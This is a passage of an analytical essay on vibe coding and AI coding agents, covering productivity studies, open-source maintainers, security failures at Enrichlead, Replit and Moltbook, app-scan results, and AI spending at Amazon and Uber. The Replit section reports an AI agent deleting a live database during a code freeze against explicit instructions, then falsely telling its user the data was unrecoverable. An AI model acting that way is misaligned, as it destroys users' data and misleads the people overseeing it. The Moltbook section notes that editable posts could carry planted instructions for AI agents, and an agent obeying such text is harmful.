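Academic researchers with no product to sell have studied the same question in open-source software. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* compared each of 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor with similar projects that did not use it, again using difference-in-differences. Cursor leaves configuration files in a repository, which He and colleagues used to identify the adopters. In the first month, these projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. After two months the gain had disappeared.

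Warnings from static analysis, which scans code for likely mistakes without running it, rose by 30 percent, and code complexity, a measure of how hard code is to follow, rose by 41 percent. Both side effects lasted. He and colleagues then examined the order of events within projects and found that growth in warnings and complexity predicted slower work later. So the speed of the first month seems to have made the following months slower.

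Demirer and colleagues found gains that persisted 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Their results may differ from those of He and colleagues because they followed developers rather than projects. A developer who adopts an agent takes it to every project she works on, but she may lose interest in any one project once the exciting part is over. The tools also differed, since He and colleagues studied early adopters of Cursor, before the stronger agents of late 2025.

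Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, repeated the exercise with autonomous agents. They dated adoption from an agent's first pull request to a project. Projects gained a lot of speed only if agents were their first visible AI tool. Where developers had already been using an AI editor, the gain was small or brief, but warnings and complexity rose in both groups. This is another reason to be careful about adding the gains from successive generations of tools, as the 17.3-fold figure for lines of code does.

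The evidence on reviewers in open source does not match the evidence from firms. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) compares the work of 669 developers in 103 projects before and after agents came into use there. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, which resembled the rubber-stamping Woodruff expected. Agents were probably not the cause, because 228 developers in projects without agents changed in the same way. Developers who worked with agents tested slightly more and wrote pull request descriptions that were 77 percent longer. The slow, demanding reviews at the Jellyfish firms may therefore depend on employers paying people to read carefully.

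### The reviewers nobody pays

Open-source projects also receive work from strangers, and AI has made that work easier to send but not easier to check. curl, a tool for transferring data over networks, runs on billions of devices and is maintained by a small group led by the Swedish developer Daniel Stenberg. From 2019 the project paid people who reported security flaws. Stenberg closed this bounty programme at the end of January 2026 because a stream of worthless reports, many of them evidently AI-generated, was taking up the maintainers' time.

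He said that more than 15 percent of reports used to describe a real flaw, but fewer than 5 percent did in 2025. Maintainers therefore went from reading about seven reports to find one flaw to reading twenty or more. A false report can take hours to rule out, though its sender may have spent only a minute on it. The reward encouraged people to send reports on the chance of being paid, so removing it was sensible.

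In 2025 a security researcher, Joshua Rogers, sent Stenberg a long list of possible bugs that he had found with AI tools and then checked, and it led to dozens of fixes. The fault therefore lay with the people who flooded the programme with unchecked reports, not with AI as such. They treated bug reports much as a vibe coder treats code, except that someone else had to deal with the errors.

Vibe coding can also hurt open source even when nobody sends the maintainers anything. Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026) model this in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*. Open-source projects are free, so maintainers earn their return indirectly. People who use a project read its documentation, report bugs and recommend it, and some of them buy a paid version or hire the maintainer. When an AI agent picks the project and writes the code that uses it, the person giving the instructions may not know its name.

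In the model, each user chooses between working with open-source code directly and having an agent do it, and each developer decides whether a project will repay the cost of creating and sharing it. Vibe coding makes software cheaper to build, which increases the use of open-source code, but it also cuts the maintainer's return per user. Say a project has 1,000 users who bring its maintainer $10 each on average. With vibe coding it gets 2,000 users, but only the 500 who use it directly still bring in $10 each, so the maintainer's income falls from $10,000 to $5,000. If maintainers have no other income, fewer of them start or share projects, the quality of the available code drops, and everyone can end up worse off even though each user builds software faster.

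Something like this has happened to Tailwind CSS, a widely used toolkit for styling web pages. Its creator, Adam Wathan, said in January 2026 that visits to its documentation had fallen by about 40 percent since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80 percent, although more people were using Tailwind than ever. People found out about the company's paid products through the documentation.

The gloomy result depends on how maintainers get paid. Large companies employ many of the people who work on the most important projects because they need the software themselves, and vibe coding doesn't remove that need. AI companies could also share revenue with the projects their agents use. Maintainers can use agents too, which lowers the cost of keeping a project going, and a large enough drop could make up for the lost income.

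## Applications shipped unread: Enrichlead, Replit and Moltbook

The companies in the Jellyfish data pay engineers to read code before it reaches customers. Someone who vibe codes in the strict sense doesn't read the code, and if she works alone, nobody else does either. Between March 2025 and February 2026, three people who built software by prompting ran into serious trouble in public. Their cases show what a builder can miss by judging an app only by how it runs.

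### Enrichlead's keys and paywall

Enrichlead supplied businesses with sales leads. Its founder, Leo, was not a programmer. According to Indie Hackers' *Vibe coding has a security problem*, he vibe-coded the app, posted about it as he went and was soon earning money from it. Some developers took his boasting as a challenge. In March 2025 he posted a thread saying "guys, I'm under attack", according to eChai Ventures' *AI coding*, a reading list for founders.

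Enrichlead's attackers had several security holes to use, including API keys in code that users could open. An API key is a secret string of characters that a program sends with its requests to prove it has permission, so anyone who copies the key can make the same requests. If the key is for a paid service, the owner is billed for those requests.

The second hole was the paywall, which relied on CSS, the language that controls how a web page looks. Such a paywall sends the paid material to every visitor and hides it with a styling rule. Browsers let anyone change a page's styling, so a visitor can delete the rule and read everything for free.

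Leo could not have found either fault by using the app normally, because the page looked locked and requests made with the exposed key went through. A programmer reading the code would probably have spotted both in minutes, because the key was in plain text and no server code checked who had paid.

Channing Allen, who wrote the Indie Hackers article, offered other non-programmers some prompts to paste into Cursor. One asked for a paywall that runs entirely in the browser and identifies subscribers by a flag stored there, which any visitor could set. Allen admitted that such fixes were flimsy and only bought time. A commenter called the idea terrible and said paywalls belong on the server. A founder who can't read code has little basis for choosing between Allen's advice and the commenter's. Leo shut the app down a few hours after the article appeared.

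### Replit and the code freeze

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies. In July 2025 he tried Replit and had a prototype within a few hours. He then began building a database of business executives and soon called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that he was charged $607.70 in three and a half days on top of his $25 monthly plan, and expected to spend about $8,000 a month.

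After nine days, Replit's agent deleted the app's live database, which contained records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Lemkin wrote on SaaStr that he had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system, and had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters.

Fortune (2025) reported that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it generated a confession that it had panicked after a query returned no data. A model produces such an explanation in the same way as any other text, so the confession is weak evidence of why the agent ran the command. The agent also wrote that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin restored it with a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state. Replit's quick-start guide explained that a rollback also reverses changes to the database, as The Stack pointed out. Lemkin told Fortune that he now knew to challenge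 such answers.

The underlying fault was that Replit used a single database for testing and live data, and the agent had permission to change it. A model may not follow an instruction in a prompt, even one written in capital letters, but a database rejects any command that the agent's permissions don't cover.

A developer who checked the app's setup would have seen that its test and live versions shared a database. Lemkin wrote that this had never occurred to him. Reading the code line by line might not have helped, but someone who approved each command before it ran could have refused the deletion.

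Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones automatically, improve rollbacks and add a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Lemkin thought the separation would have prevented the deletion, but he saw no way to enforce a code freeze on Replit or its competitors.

### Moltbook and row-level access

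Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and comment. It opened on 28 January 2026 and went viral within days, and Karpathy was among its admirers. Its founder said he "didn't write a single line of code". *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, describes how Wiz researchers browsed the site as ordinary visitors on 31 January and within minutes found a way to read and change its entire database.

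Moltbook kept its data on Supabase, a database service popular with vibe coders because it is easy to set up. Supabase lets a web page query the database directly from a visitor's browser. The page sends a key with each query, and anyone can find that key in the page's code. Supabase intends the key to be public, because it only identifies the project. The data is protected by row-level security, a set of database rules that determine which rows of a table each person may read or change.

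Suppose a table holds 1,000 private messages, one per row, and three of them belong to Ann. Her page requests only her messages and shows three. If the database has a rule that people may read only their own rows, she still gets three when she changes the query to request every message. Without the rule, she gets all 1,000. The page looks the same in both cases, so a vibe coder who tests the app by using it can't tell whether the rule exists.

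Moltbook had no such rules. Wiz could read login tokens for 1.5 million agents, which an attacker could have used to take over their accounts. It could also read about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained keys for OpenAI's services. The agents belonged to only about 17,000 people, an average of about 88 each, because the site did not limit how many a person could register.

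Wiz also found that it could edit any post, and changed one to prove it. AI agents read the posts, so an attacker could have planted instructions for them. Moltbook's maintainer needed four rounds of fixes and closed the last hole less than three hours after Wiz's first report. The first round stopped outsiders from reading the most sensitive tables but still let them edit posts.

This fault would have been harder for a reader to spot than Enrichlead's, because nothing in the code was visibly wrong. It was normal for the key to be exposed, but the row-level security rules were missing. Somebody who knew Supabase would have looked for them. Wiz suggests that AI assistants could turn on row-level security by default. Like Replit's separation of databases, this would protect people who never read the code.

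### How common are such flaws?

Three notorious cases can't show how often vibe-coded apps fail. Michels and colleagues give the same warning about the failures in their review, because they stopped collecting cases once a pattern was clear. Security companies have tried to measure the problem by scanning many apps for flaws. These companies sell protection against such flaws, so they have an interest in alarming results, and each chose its apps differently.

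Escape, which makes security scanners, gathered 5,600 web apps in autumn 2025 and described the process in its *Methodology*. It began with a directory where people announce apps built with Lovable and added others from Reddit and from Shodan, a search engine for computers connected to the internet. In the apps, it found more than 2,000 vulnerabilities, over 400 exposed secrets such as keys, and 175 cases of exposed personal data. Most of the apps came from Lovable, and apps that people promote publicly may differ from the rest. Escape probably missed some flaws, because it avoided any test that might disrupt a live app.

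In *We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws!* (2026), Symbiotic Security reported crawling 65,643 web addresses and scanning 1,072 vibe-coded apps that used Supabase. Of those apps, 98 percent had a security issue of some severity, and 16 percent had a critical flaw.

The largest count came from Red Access, an Israeli security company, in May 2026. Its researchers could find apps with ordinary Google and Bing searches because Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify let customers host them on the platforms' own domains, according to WIRED's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Expose Corporate and Personal Data*. They found 380,000 public pages, apps and other items. About 5,000 looked corporate, and more than 2,000 of those held sensitive data, according to The Hacker News' *What 2,000 Exposed Vibe-Coded Apps Reveal* (2026). Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports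 that all 5,000 contained sensitive data, but WIRED's report supports the lower figure.

The counts look smaller as shares of what each company examined. The table also includes an older finding from May 2025 that 170 of 1,645 apps made with Lovable let anyone read personal information.

| Scan | What it covered | Share affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lovable apps, May 2025 | 1,645 apps from one builder | 10 percent exposed personal information |
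| Escape, autumn 2025 | 5,600 apps, mostly from Lovable | at most 3 percent exposed personal data |
| Symbiotic Security, May 2026 | 1,072 apps with a Supabase database | 16 percent had a critical flaw |
| Red Access, May 2026 | 380,000 public items on four platforms | about 0.5 percent held sensitive corporate data |

The share depends mostly on what is in the sample. An app with a database has something to leak, whereas many of Red Access's 380,000 items were probably simple pages that their owners wanted everyone to see. The 3 percent figure for Escape assumes that each of the 175 cases came from a different app. Beginners also make mistakes when they build websites by hand, and none of the companies scanned similar apps written by people, so the scans can't show how much of the risk comes from vibe coding.

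The platforms disputed Red Access's account. Base44 said Red Access had withheld the addresses Base44 needed to investigate, and that the owners of two of the apps had made them public on purpose. Masad said that Replit's users choose whether an app is public, so a public app is not evidence of a flaw. But Axios checked several of the apps itself and found a Brazilian bank's internal financial information and a British supplier's unredacted conversations with customers.

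According to Red Access, some of the tools made apps public unless the user changed a setting. Reading the code would not have revealed this default setting. An employee who publishes an internal tool without telling anyone also bypasses the colleagues who would normally check who can see it.

### Whether the models write safer code

Better models might make reading less necessary, but the evidence on security is mixed. Veracode, which sells software for finding security flaws, gives AI models programming tasks where security matters but the prompt doesn't mention it, then checks the code for known weaknesses. In its July 2026 report, *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer*, the models passed 56 percent of the time on average, compared with 55 percent in its first report. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, passed 68 percent of the time. Nearly all of the models' code was free of syntax errors,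 so it would have looked fine to someone who only ran it.

The averages hide wide differences between kinds of flaw. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* gives a pass rate of 83 percent for SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form, and 15 percent for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants a script that runs in other visitors' browsers. Preventing cross-site scripting often requires knowing how data moves through the whole program, which a model can't see in a short exercise.

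The main limit of the test is that Veracode used bare models, without the agents, automatic checks and human reviewers that many developers have. The 44 percent failure rate applies to tasks chosen for their security risks, so it is not the share of all AI-written code that is unsafe.

In a 2026 test, the security company Xint had AI build complete new apps, one set from a careful specification and another from casual requests, and convert an older program to a modern design. Xint found 434 exploitable flaws, according to SecurityWeek's *Vibe-Coded Apps Riddled With Exploitable Security Flaws*. It had expected many injection flaws, including cross-site scripting, but found very few, which it took as a sign that AI companies had improved their models.

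The most common problem was that nothing stopped a visitor from overloading the app with requests. Access control faults came second, and they made up a larger share of the flaws in the big converted program than in the small new apps. Of the 23 critical flaws, 11 were keys or passwords written into the code or left at their defaults, much like Enrichlead's keys over a year earlier. These flaws are mostly omissions that a person wouldn't notice by testing the features she asked for.

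### What people who can't program gain

For someone who can't program, there is often no speed gain to calculate, because she would never have finished the app without AI. The tenfold claim has no clear meaning for her, but the value gain still does. If she would otherwise have hired a developer, the useful comparison is between the developer's price and the cost of the tool plus her own time. Often, though, she would have used a spreadsheet or no software at all.

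Replit's advertising features an operations manager with no coding skills whose software saved his company $145,000. If his ordinary work was worth $100,000 a year and the saving came within a year, his work that year was worth 2.45 times as much as before. He is one successful customer, and most tools save far less. But non-programmers who solve an expensive problem can increase the value of their work more than professionals who only write code faster.

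Lemkin is a better documented example, partly because he published his failures. SaaStr's *We've Now Shipped 3 Vibe Coded Apps to Production*, written after the deletion, describes three apps he launched in 30 days: a new home page, a calculator that estimates a startup's value from more than 4,000 past deals, and an AI mentor that has held over 40,000 conversations with founders. He thought this pace would have been impossible with traditional development, but wrote that the experience was far from the "10x developer overnight" story that founders were telling each other.

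All three apps were simple, and he had done the hard part elsewhere. He worked out the calculator's statistics in a separate tool before asking Replit to build the page around them. The mentor was already running on another company's service, and he needed two days to build a new interface for it. The executive database still hadn't launched after more than 100 hours of work. Its login system had been so complicated that it broke and leaked data.

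Even the simple apps had faults that were hard to notice. A rounding error in the calculator distorted the valuation of deals under $5 million by 37 percent. It passed Lemkin's basic tests, and he needed three weeks to find it because it appeared only with certain kinds of deal. He now reads the critical parts of the code, even where he doesn't follow every detail, so he no longer vibe codes in the strict sense. He also warns that an app that seems 80 to 85 percent complete may need another six to eight weeks if it is at all complex.

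SaaStr has since reported more than 12 apps with over 800,000 uses in total. In Sacra's *Chief AI Officer at GenAIPI on building a million-dollar business with Replit*, an executive says his company, which has no developers, brought in about a million dollars within a year from a product it builds and runs entirely on Replit. He rejects the idea that Replit takes a project only 50 or 80 percent of the way. Both accounts are self-reported, and people whose apps earned nothing rarely give interviews about them.

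### Who does it well

In *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (2026), Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su of ETH Zürich tested what distinguishes successful vibe coders. They had 100 students complete programming tasks in a vibe coding environment, where the students described what they wanted and judged the running app without editing the code. Eight experts had agreed on the tasks, one of which was to rebuild a meal-planning app. The students also took tests of computer science, writing and general cognitive ability.

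Students who were better at computer science or writing got better results. Skill in computer science still predicted success after the researchers allowed for general cognitive ability. Knowledge of programming is probably useful even when nobody touches the code, because it helps people work out what to ask for and what might be wrong.

heise online's *What makes good vibe coders?* reports that students who used AI more in everyday life did worse. Students who struggle may turn to AI more, so this doesn't show that using it made them worse. Because all 100 students had taken an introductory computer science course, the study can't show how a non-programmer like Leo would compare with them.

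### What the builder learns

Lemkin wrote that his unfinished database rested on "architectural decisions I don't fully understand". An app is hard to repair when its builder doesn't understand it, and the builder may also learn little from making it. In January 2026 Anthropic published a randomised trial of how using AI affects learning, by two of its researchers, Shen and Tamkin. They gave 52 mostly junior software engineers a task that required learning something new, and let half of them use AI. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on what they had learned.

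The engineers with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but scored 17 points lower on the quiz. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) summarizes the gap as 0.738 standard deviations with a *p* value of 0.010, so a gap this large would appear in only about 1 in 100 trials if AI made no difference. These numbers imply a confidence interval of roughly 4 to 30 points, so the loss was probably real but could have been small. The result runs against Anthropic's interest, since it sells AI coding tools.

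Participants who delegated the work to the AI had the lowest scores. They were the closest in the trial to vibe coders, but they chose to delegate and may have been less interested or less able to begin with. Only the overall gap between the two groups comes from random assignment.

An experienced engineer may not mind learning nothing from a throwaway app, but a beginner has more to lose. The Zürich students who knew more computer science were better at vibe coding. If the Anthropic result also holds for beginners, those who delegate everything from the start will be slower to learn the computer science that would help them vibe code well.

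## Companies that acted on the promise: Amazon and Uber

Leo and Lemkin decided for themselves how far to rely on AI, but managers at Amazon and Uber pressed thousands of engineers to use it and tracked how many did. By May 2026 Amazon had shut down a leaderboard that encouraged waste, and Uber had used up its AI coding budget for the year. Both companies still want their engineers to use AI, but Amazon has changed what it tracks and Uber has limited how much each employee can spend on it.

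### Amazon's leaderboard

Amazon set a target of having more than 80 percent of its developers use AI every week. A group of employees built Kirorank, a leaderboard of colleagues' activity on Kiro, Amazon's AI coding platform. It ranked them by token use. Tokens are the short pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that AI companies count when they bill for a model.

Some employees gave agents pointless tasks to climb the ranking, according to heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, which summarises a May 2026 Financial Times report. ("Tokenmaxxing" means using as many tokens as possible.) One employee told 404 Media that they had cheated after managers complained about their low use of AI. Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, reported that Amazon had told staff token use would not affect performance reviews, but that some suspected managers were watching it anyway.

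Amazon closed Kirorank that month. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI," according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*. The company told the Financial Times that the leaderboard had never been an approved tool, but announced internally that it was closing the leaderboard because it had met its goal of getting people to use AI. Several employees told 404 Media they thought the real reasons were cheating and cost.

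Meta had a similar leaderboard, also built by an employee, which ranked about 85,000 workers. They used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, an average of roughly 700 million each. Meta's leaderboard came down in April after press reports about it.

Token use is a worse measure than the share of code written by AI, because it counts what a developer consumes rather than what she produces. A developer who solves a problem with one good prompt ranks below one who leaves an agent running overnight on no useful task. Amazon now tracks "normalised deployments", which measure how regularly developers use AI for code that serves a purpose.

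In October 2026 Amazon published Terkowitz's memo to its engineers, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (2026). He called token counts and lines of code "deeply flawed" measures and warned that using them as targets would raise costs and make software more complicated. But he wrote that these measures correlate well with the results that matter, partly because the teams that have embraced AI the most deliver more. This is probably true, but those teams may have been delivering more before they had AI.

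The memo may help Amazon find out where AI doesn't work. It advises engineers whose work does not benefit from AI to document why and treat the result as "a finding, not a failing" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*). The leaderboard had given those engineers a reason to hide that AI wasn't helping. Terkowitz also wants managers to ask whether the heaviest users' output has risen in line with their use.

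Amazon has also had a success, according to Bishop (2026) in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*. A team called Velocity Labs took an open-source AI model from concept to public release in less than a week. That is very fast, but it is one project by one special team.

### The March outages and the two-person rule

In early March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had four serious failures in a week. NDTV, relaying Business Insider's account of internal documents, describes two of them. On 2 March customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, partly because of Amazon's AI assistant Q, and the company lost about 120,000 orders. On 5 March it lost 6.3 million orders after somebody changed the live system without following the formal approval process.

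An internal document prepared for a meeting about the failures listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted the line before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that Treadwell told staff the company had not fully established safeguards for using generative AI.

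Amazon denied that AI had caused the outages. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool drew from an out-of-date internal wiki, and Amazon blamed its own systems for letting the mistake spread so far. *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) points out that Amazon published the denial on 11 March, three weeks after a separate post correcting the Financial Times.

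The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amazon's denial covers the recent outages, but the deleted line was about a pattern over several months. The term "AI-assisted changes" covers both AI-written code and commands that an engineer enters on an AI tool's advice. Amazon knows more about the causes than any outsider, but it sells AI coding tools and was spending heavily on AI, so it had reason to prefer the narrower description. The incident linked to Q accounted for about 2 percent of the orders lost in the two outages that NDTV describes. The evidence that AI coding caused the outages in Amazon's shop is therefore weak, though Amazon's managers were worried enough about AI-assisted changes to mention them in writing.

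Amazon responded with a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. Two people had to review every change to those systems, and engineers had to document it and pass automatic checks. Amazon said reports that it had imposed special approvals on AI-assisted work were inaccurate, according to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*. This denial is consistent with the reset, which covers changes by both people and agents.

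If one reviewer was enough before, the rule doubles the reviewing for each change, and review was already the slow stage at the firms in the Harvard study. The delay is probably worthwhile for a checkout page that can lose 6.3 million orders. Treadwell called the rule "controlled friction" and planned to replace it with more durable safeguards, some run by AI agents.

### Uber's budget

Uber gave its engineers Claude Code in December 2025, encouraged them to use it as much as possible and ranked them by how much they used it. In April its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, disclosed that Uber had used up its 2026 budget for Claude Code, according to Quartz (2026).

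Huxiu's *Uber工程师过度使用AI编程工具导致4个月耗尽全年预算* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, put the cost of AI coding tools at $500 to $2,000 per engineer per month. It estimated the total at $24 million over four months, assuming 6,000 engineers at $1,000 a month each. This is a rough guess, because Uber has not disclosed the budget and IET gives the number of engineers as 5,000. The estimate works out to about $18 million a quarter, or 2 percent of the $951 million that Uber spent on research and development in the first quarter. If it is about right, Uber's forecast was badly wrong but the sum was small for a company of its size.

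Angelo (2026), in *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months*, quotes Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, as saying in a May podcast interview that the link between the company's AI use and better products "is not there yet". Macdonald thought that Uber might be shipping more, but found it very hard to get from the usage figures to a claim such as "25% more useful consumer features". Quartz concluded that more tokens were not bringing a corresponding rise in features, which goes further than Macdonald, who said only that Uber couldn't show a gain.

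He also expected Uber to start weighing the cost of tokens against the cost of staff. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, was more enthusiastic, telling investors that month that the tools were giving employees "superpowers".

Uber has since brought its costs under control. Bloomberg reported that by June the company had limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each coding tool, with exceptions on request (cited in 江瀚视野, 2026, *四个月烧光全年AI预算，为啥连Uber也烧不起token了？*). In August Naga wrote that the cost per token had fallen while four times as many employees were using the most advanced tools (Rogelberg, 2026, *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*).

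Uber has explained how it did this. Its engineers wrote total spending as a product of six numbers and tried to shrink each one separately:

spending = people using agents × sessions each person starts × messages in a session × model calls for each message × tokens in a call × cost of a token

To lower the price per token, Uber built a test from 1,075 of its own merged pull requests and used it to choose a suitable model for each kind of work. To cut the cost of long sessions, it adjusted prompt caching, which stores text that a model has already processed so that reusing it costs less. Uber matched the storage time to how long engineers usually pause. A dashboard also flags wasteful sessions.

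Between February and August, the number of Uber employees using agents each week grew 7-fold and their requests grew 9.4-fold. Spending has been stable since May, according to *Running Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (QCon San Francisco, 2026), the outline of a talk by an Uber engineer. If spending had doubled between February and May, for example, each request would now cost about 79 percent less than in February.

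The outline also attributes more than 70 percent of Uber's pull requests to agents. Neither that figure nor the savings settles Macdonald's question about useful features. But cheaper requests lower the gain Uber needs for the tools to pay for themselves.

### Stripe, Shopify and the companies that cut jobs

Other companies report more success. The payments company Stripe merges more than 1,300 pull requests a week that contain no human-written code, though people review them. Jellyfish's comparison firms merged 1.12 pull requests per engineer per week, and at that rate Stripe would need nearly 1,200 engineers to match its agents. Its actual gain is probably smaller, because companies tend to give agents small, well-defined jobs, and Stripe's engineers still have to write the instructions and read the results. Even so, thousands of merged changes a month are good evidence that agents can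 do routine work at a company that handles other people's money.

In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of Shopify, which makes software for online shops, told staff that using AI was "a baseline expectation" and that teams asking for more people must first show why AI couldn't do the work. The rule reflects Lütke's belief about AI, but it can keep staff numbers down whether or not he is right, since a team that can't hire may do less. By September 2026 he was complaining about "slop grenades", his term for AI-generated emails and code that leave colleagues with more to review.

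Some companies have gone further and cut jobs. In February 2026 Jack Dorsey's payments company Block dismissed about 4,000 people, nearly half its workforce. Dorsey attributed the decision to productivity gains from AI and expected most companies to reach the same conclusion within a year. If the remaining staff did all of Block's previous work, each would produce a little under twice as much as before, which is far short of a tenfold gain. The cut also wasn't limited to engineers, and a company can save money by dropping work as well as by doing it faster.

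It is hard to tell whether AI is the reason for Amazon's job cuts. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote in June 2025 that efficiency gains from AI would let the company manage with fewer employees. Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs that October and 16,000 more in January. On an earnings call, Jassy attributed the October cuts to culture, saying the company had grown too fast during the pandemic, but the memo announcing them mentioned "transformative technology". Most of the people laid off in October were middle managers, whose work AI coding tools don't do.

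Salesforce also cut 4,000 jobs and gave AI as a reason, but those jobs were in customer support. The firms in the Harvard study did not significantly reduce their number of engineers after adopting agents.

### How large a gain pays for the tools

A company can work out the smallest gain that justifies its spending without measuring productivity at all. Suppose an engineer costs $200,000 a year and her work is worth what she costs. If AI makes her work 10 percent more valuable, the extra is worth $20,000 a year, so the company breaks even if it spends $20,000 a year on her tools. A 30 percent gain justifies $60,000 and a tenfold gain $1.8 million. Dividing the spending by her cost gives the gain needed:

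| Yearly spending on tools for one engineer | Gain needed to break even |
|---|---|
| $6,000 (low end of Huxiu's range for Uber) | 3 percent |
| $18,000 (Uber's limit for one tool) | 9 percent |
| $24,000 (high end of Huxiu's range) | 12 percent |
| $36,000 (Uber's limit for two tools) | 18 percent |
| $200,000 (as much as the engineer costs) | 100 percent |
| $5.2 million (an OpenClaw developer's bill, continued for a year) | 2,600 percent |

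Uber's spending therefore looks easy to justify. The 14 percent increase in finished work in the latest version of the Harvard study is uncertain, but it would be worth about $28,000 per engineer, more than the top of Huxiu's range. A gain of a few percent is also very hard to detect in a company's output, which may be why Macdonald couldn't see one.

The calculation uses the gain in value, and a company that used the gain in coding speed instead would overspend. It also leaves out costs to other people. If colleagues spend one more hour a week reviewing an engineer's extra code, that is one-fortieth of a working week, or $5,000 a year, and a 10 percent gain then justifies only $15,000 of spending on tools instead of $20,000.

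The return on additional spending also matters. Suppose an engineer's work is worth $200,000, and the first $6,000 of tokens makes her 10 percent more productive, while another $18,000 adds only two percentage points. The company spends $24,000 on tokens and gets $24,000 of extra work, so it breaks even. But the last $18,000 brought in only $4,000, and the company would be $14,000 better off without it. This is a good reason to cap spending even if AI is very useful on average.

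Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, takes the opposite view. He said that his best engineer spends the equivalent of his own salary on tokens, is "5x to 10x more productive" as a result, and should be allowed to continue with no limit. If the work is worth that much more, Meta gets four to nine extra salaries' worth of work for the price of one. If the gain is only 1.4-fold, the lower of the median answers in METR's survey, a company that spends $200,000 on tokens for an engineer earning the same amount gets $80,000 of extra work. Bosworth was also describing his best engineer, whose gain may not be typical.

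Companies can spend more on AI even as token prices fall. Rogelberg cites a Bain brief which found that the cost of a token halved in the year to December 2025 while use grew by 450 percent. With use 5.5 times as high at half the price, spending was 2.75 times as high. Osmonbekov, citing Axios, writes that an unnamed company spent $500 million on Claude in one month after failing to set limits. To break even that month from a 10 percent productivity gain alone, the company would have needed 300,000 engineers who each cost $200,000 a year.

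In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August, only 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share that had not grown. The survey covers every use of AI, not only programming, and relies on companies' own reports.

The break-even figures help explain why a real gain might not show up. A company with yearly costs of $1 billion might employ 250 engineers at $200,000 each, or $50 million in all. A 10 percent gain in their work is worth $5 million. Tools at $12,000 per engineer cost $3 million, which leaves $2 million, or 0.2 percent of the company's costs, too little to notice in a year's results. A tenfold gain would be worth an extra $450 million a year, nearly half of the company's costs.
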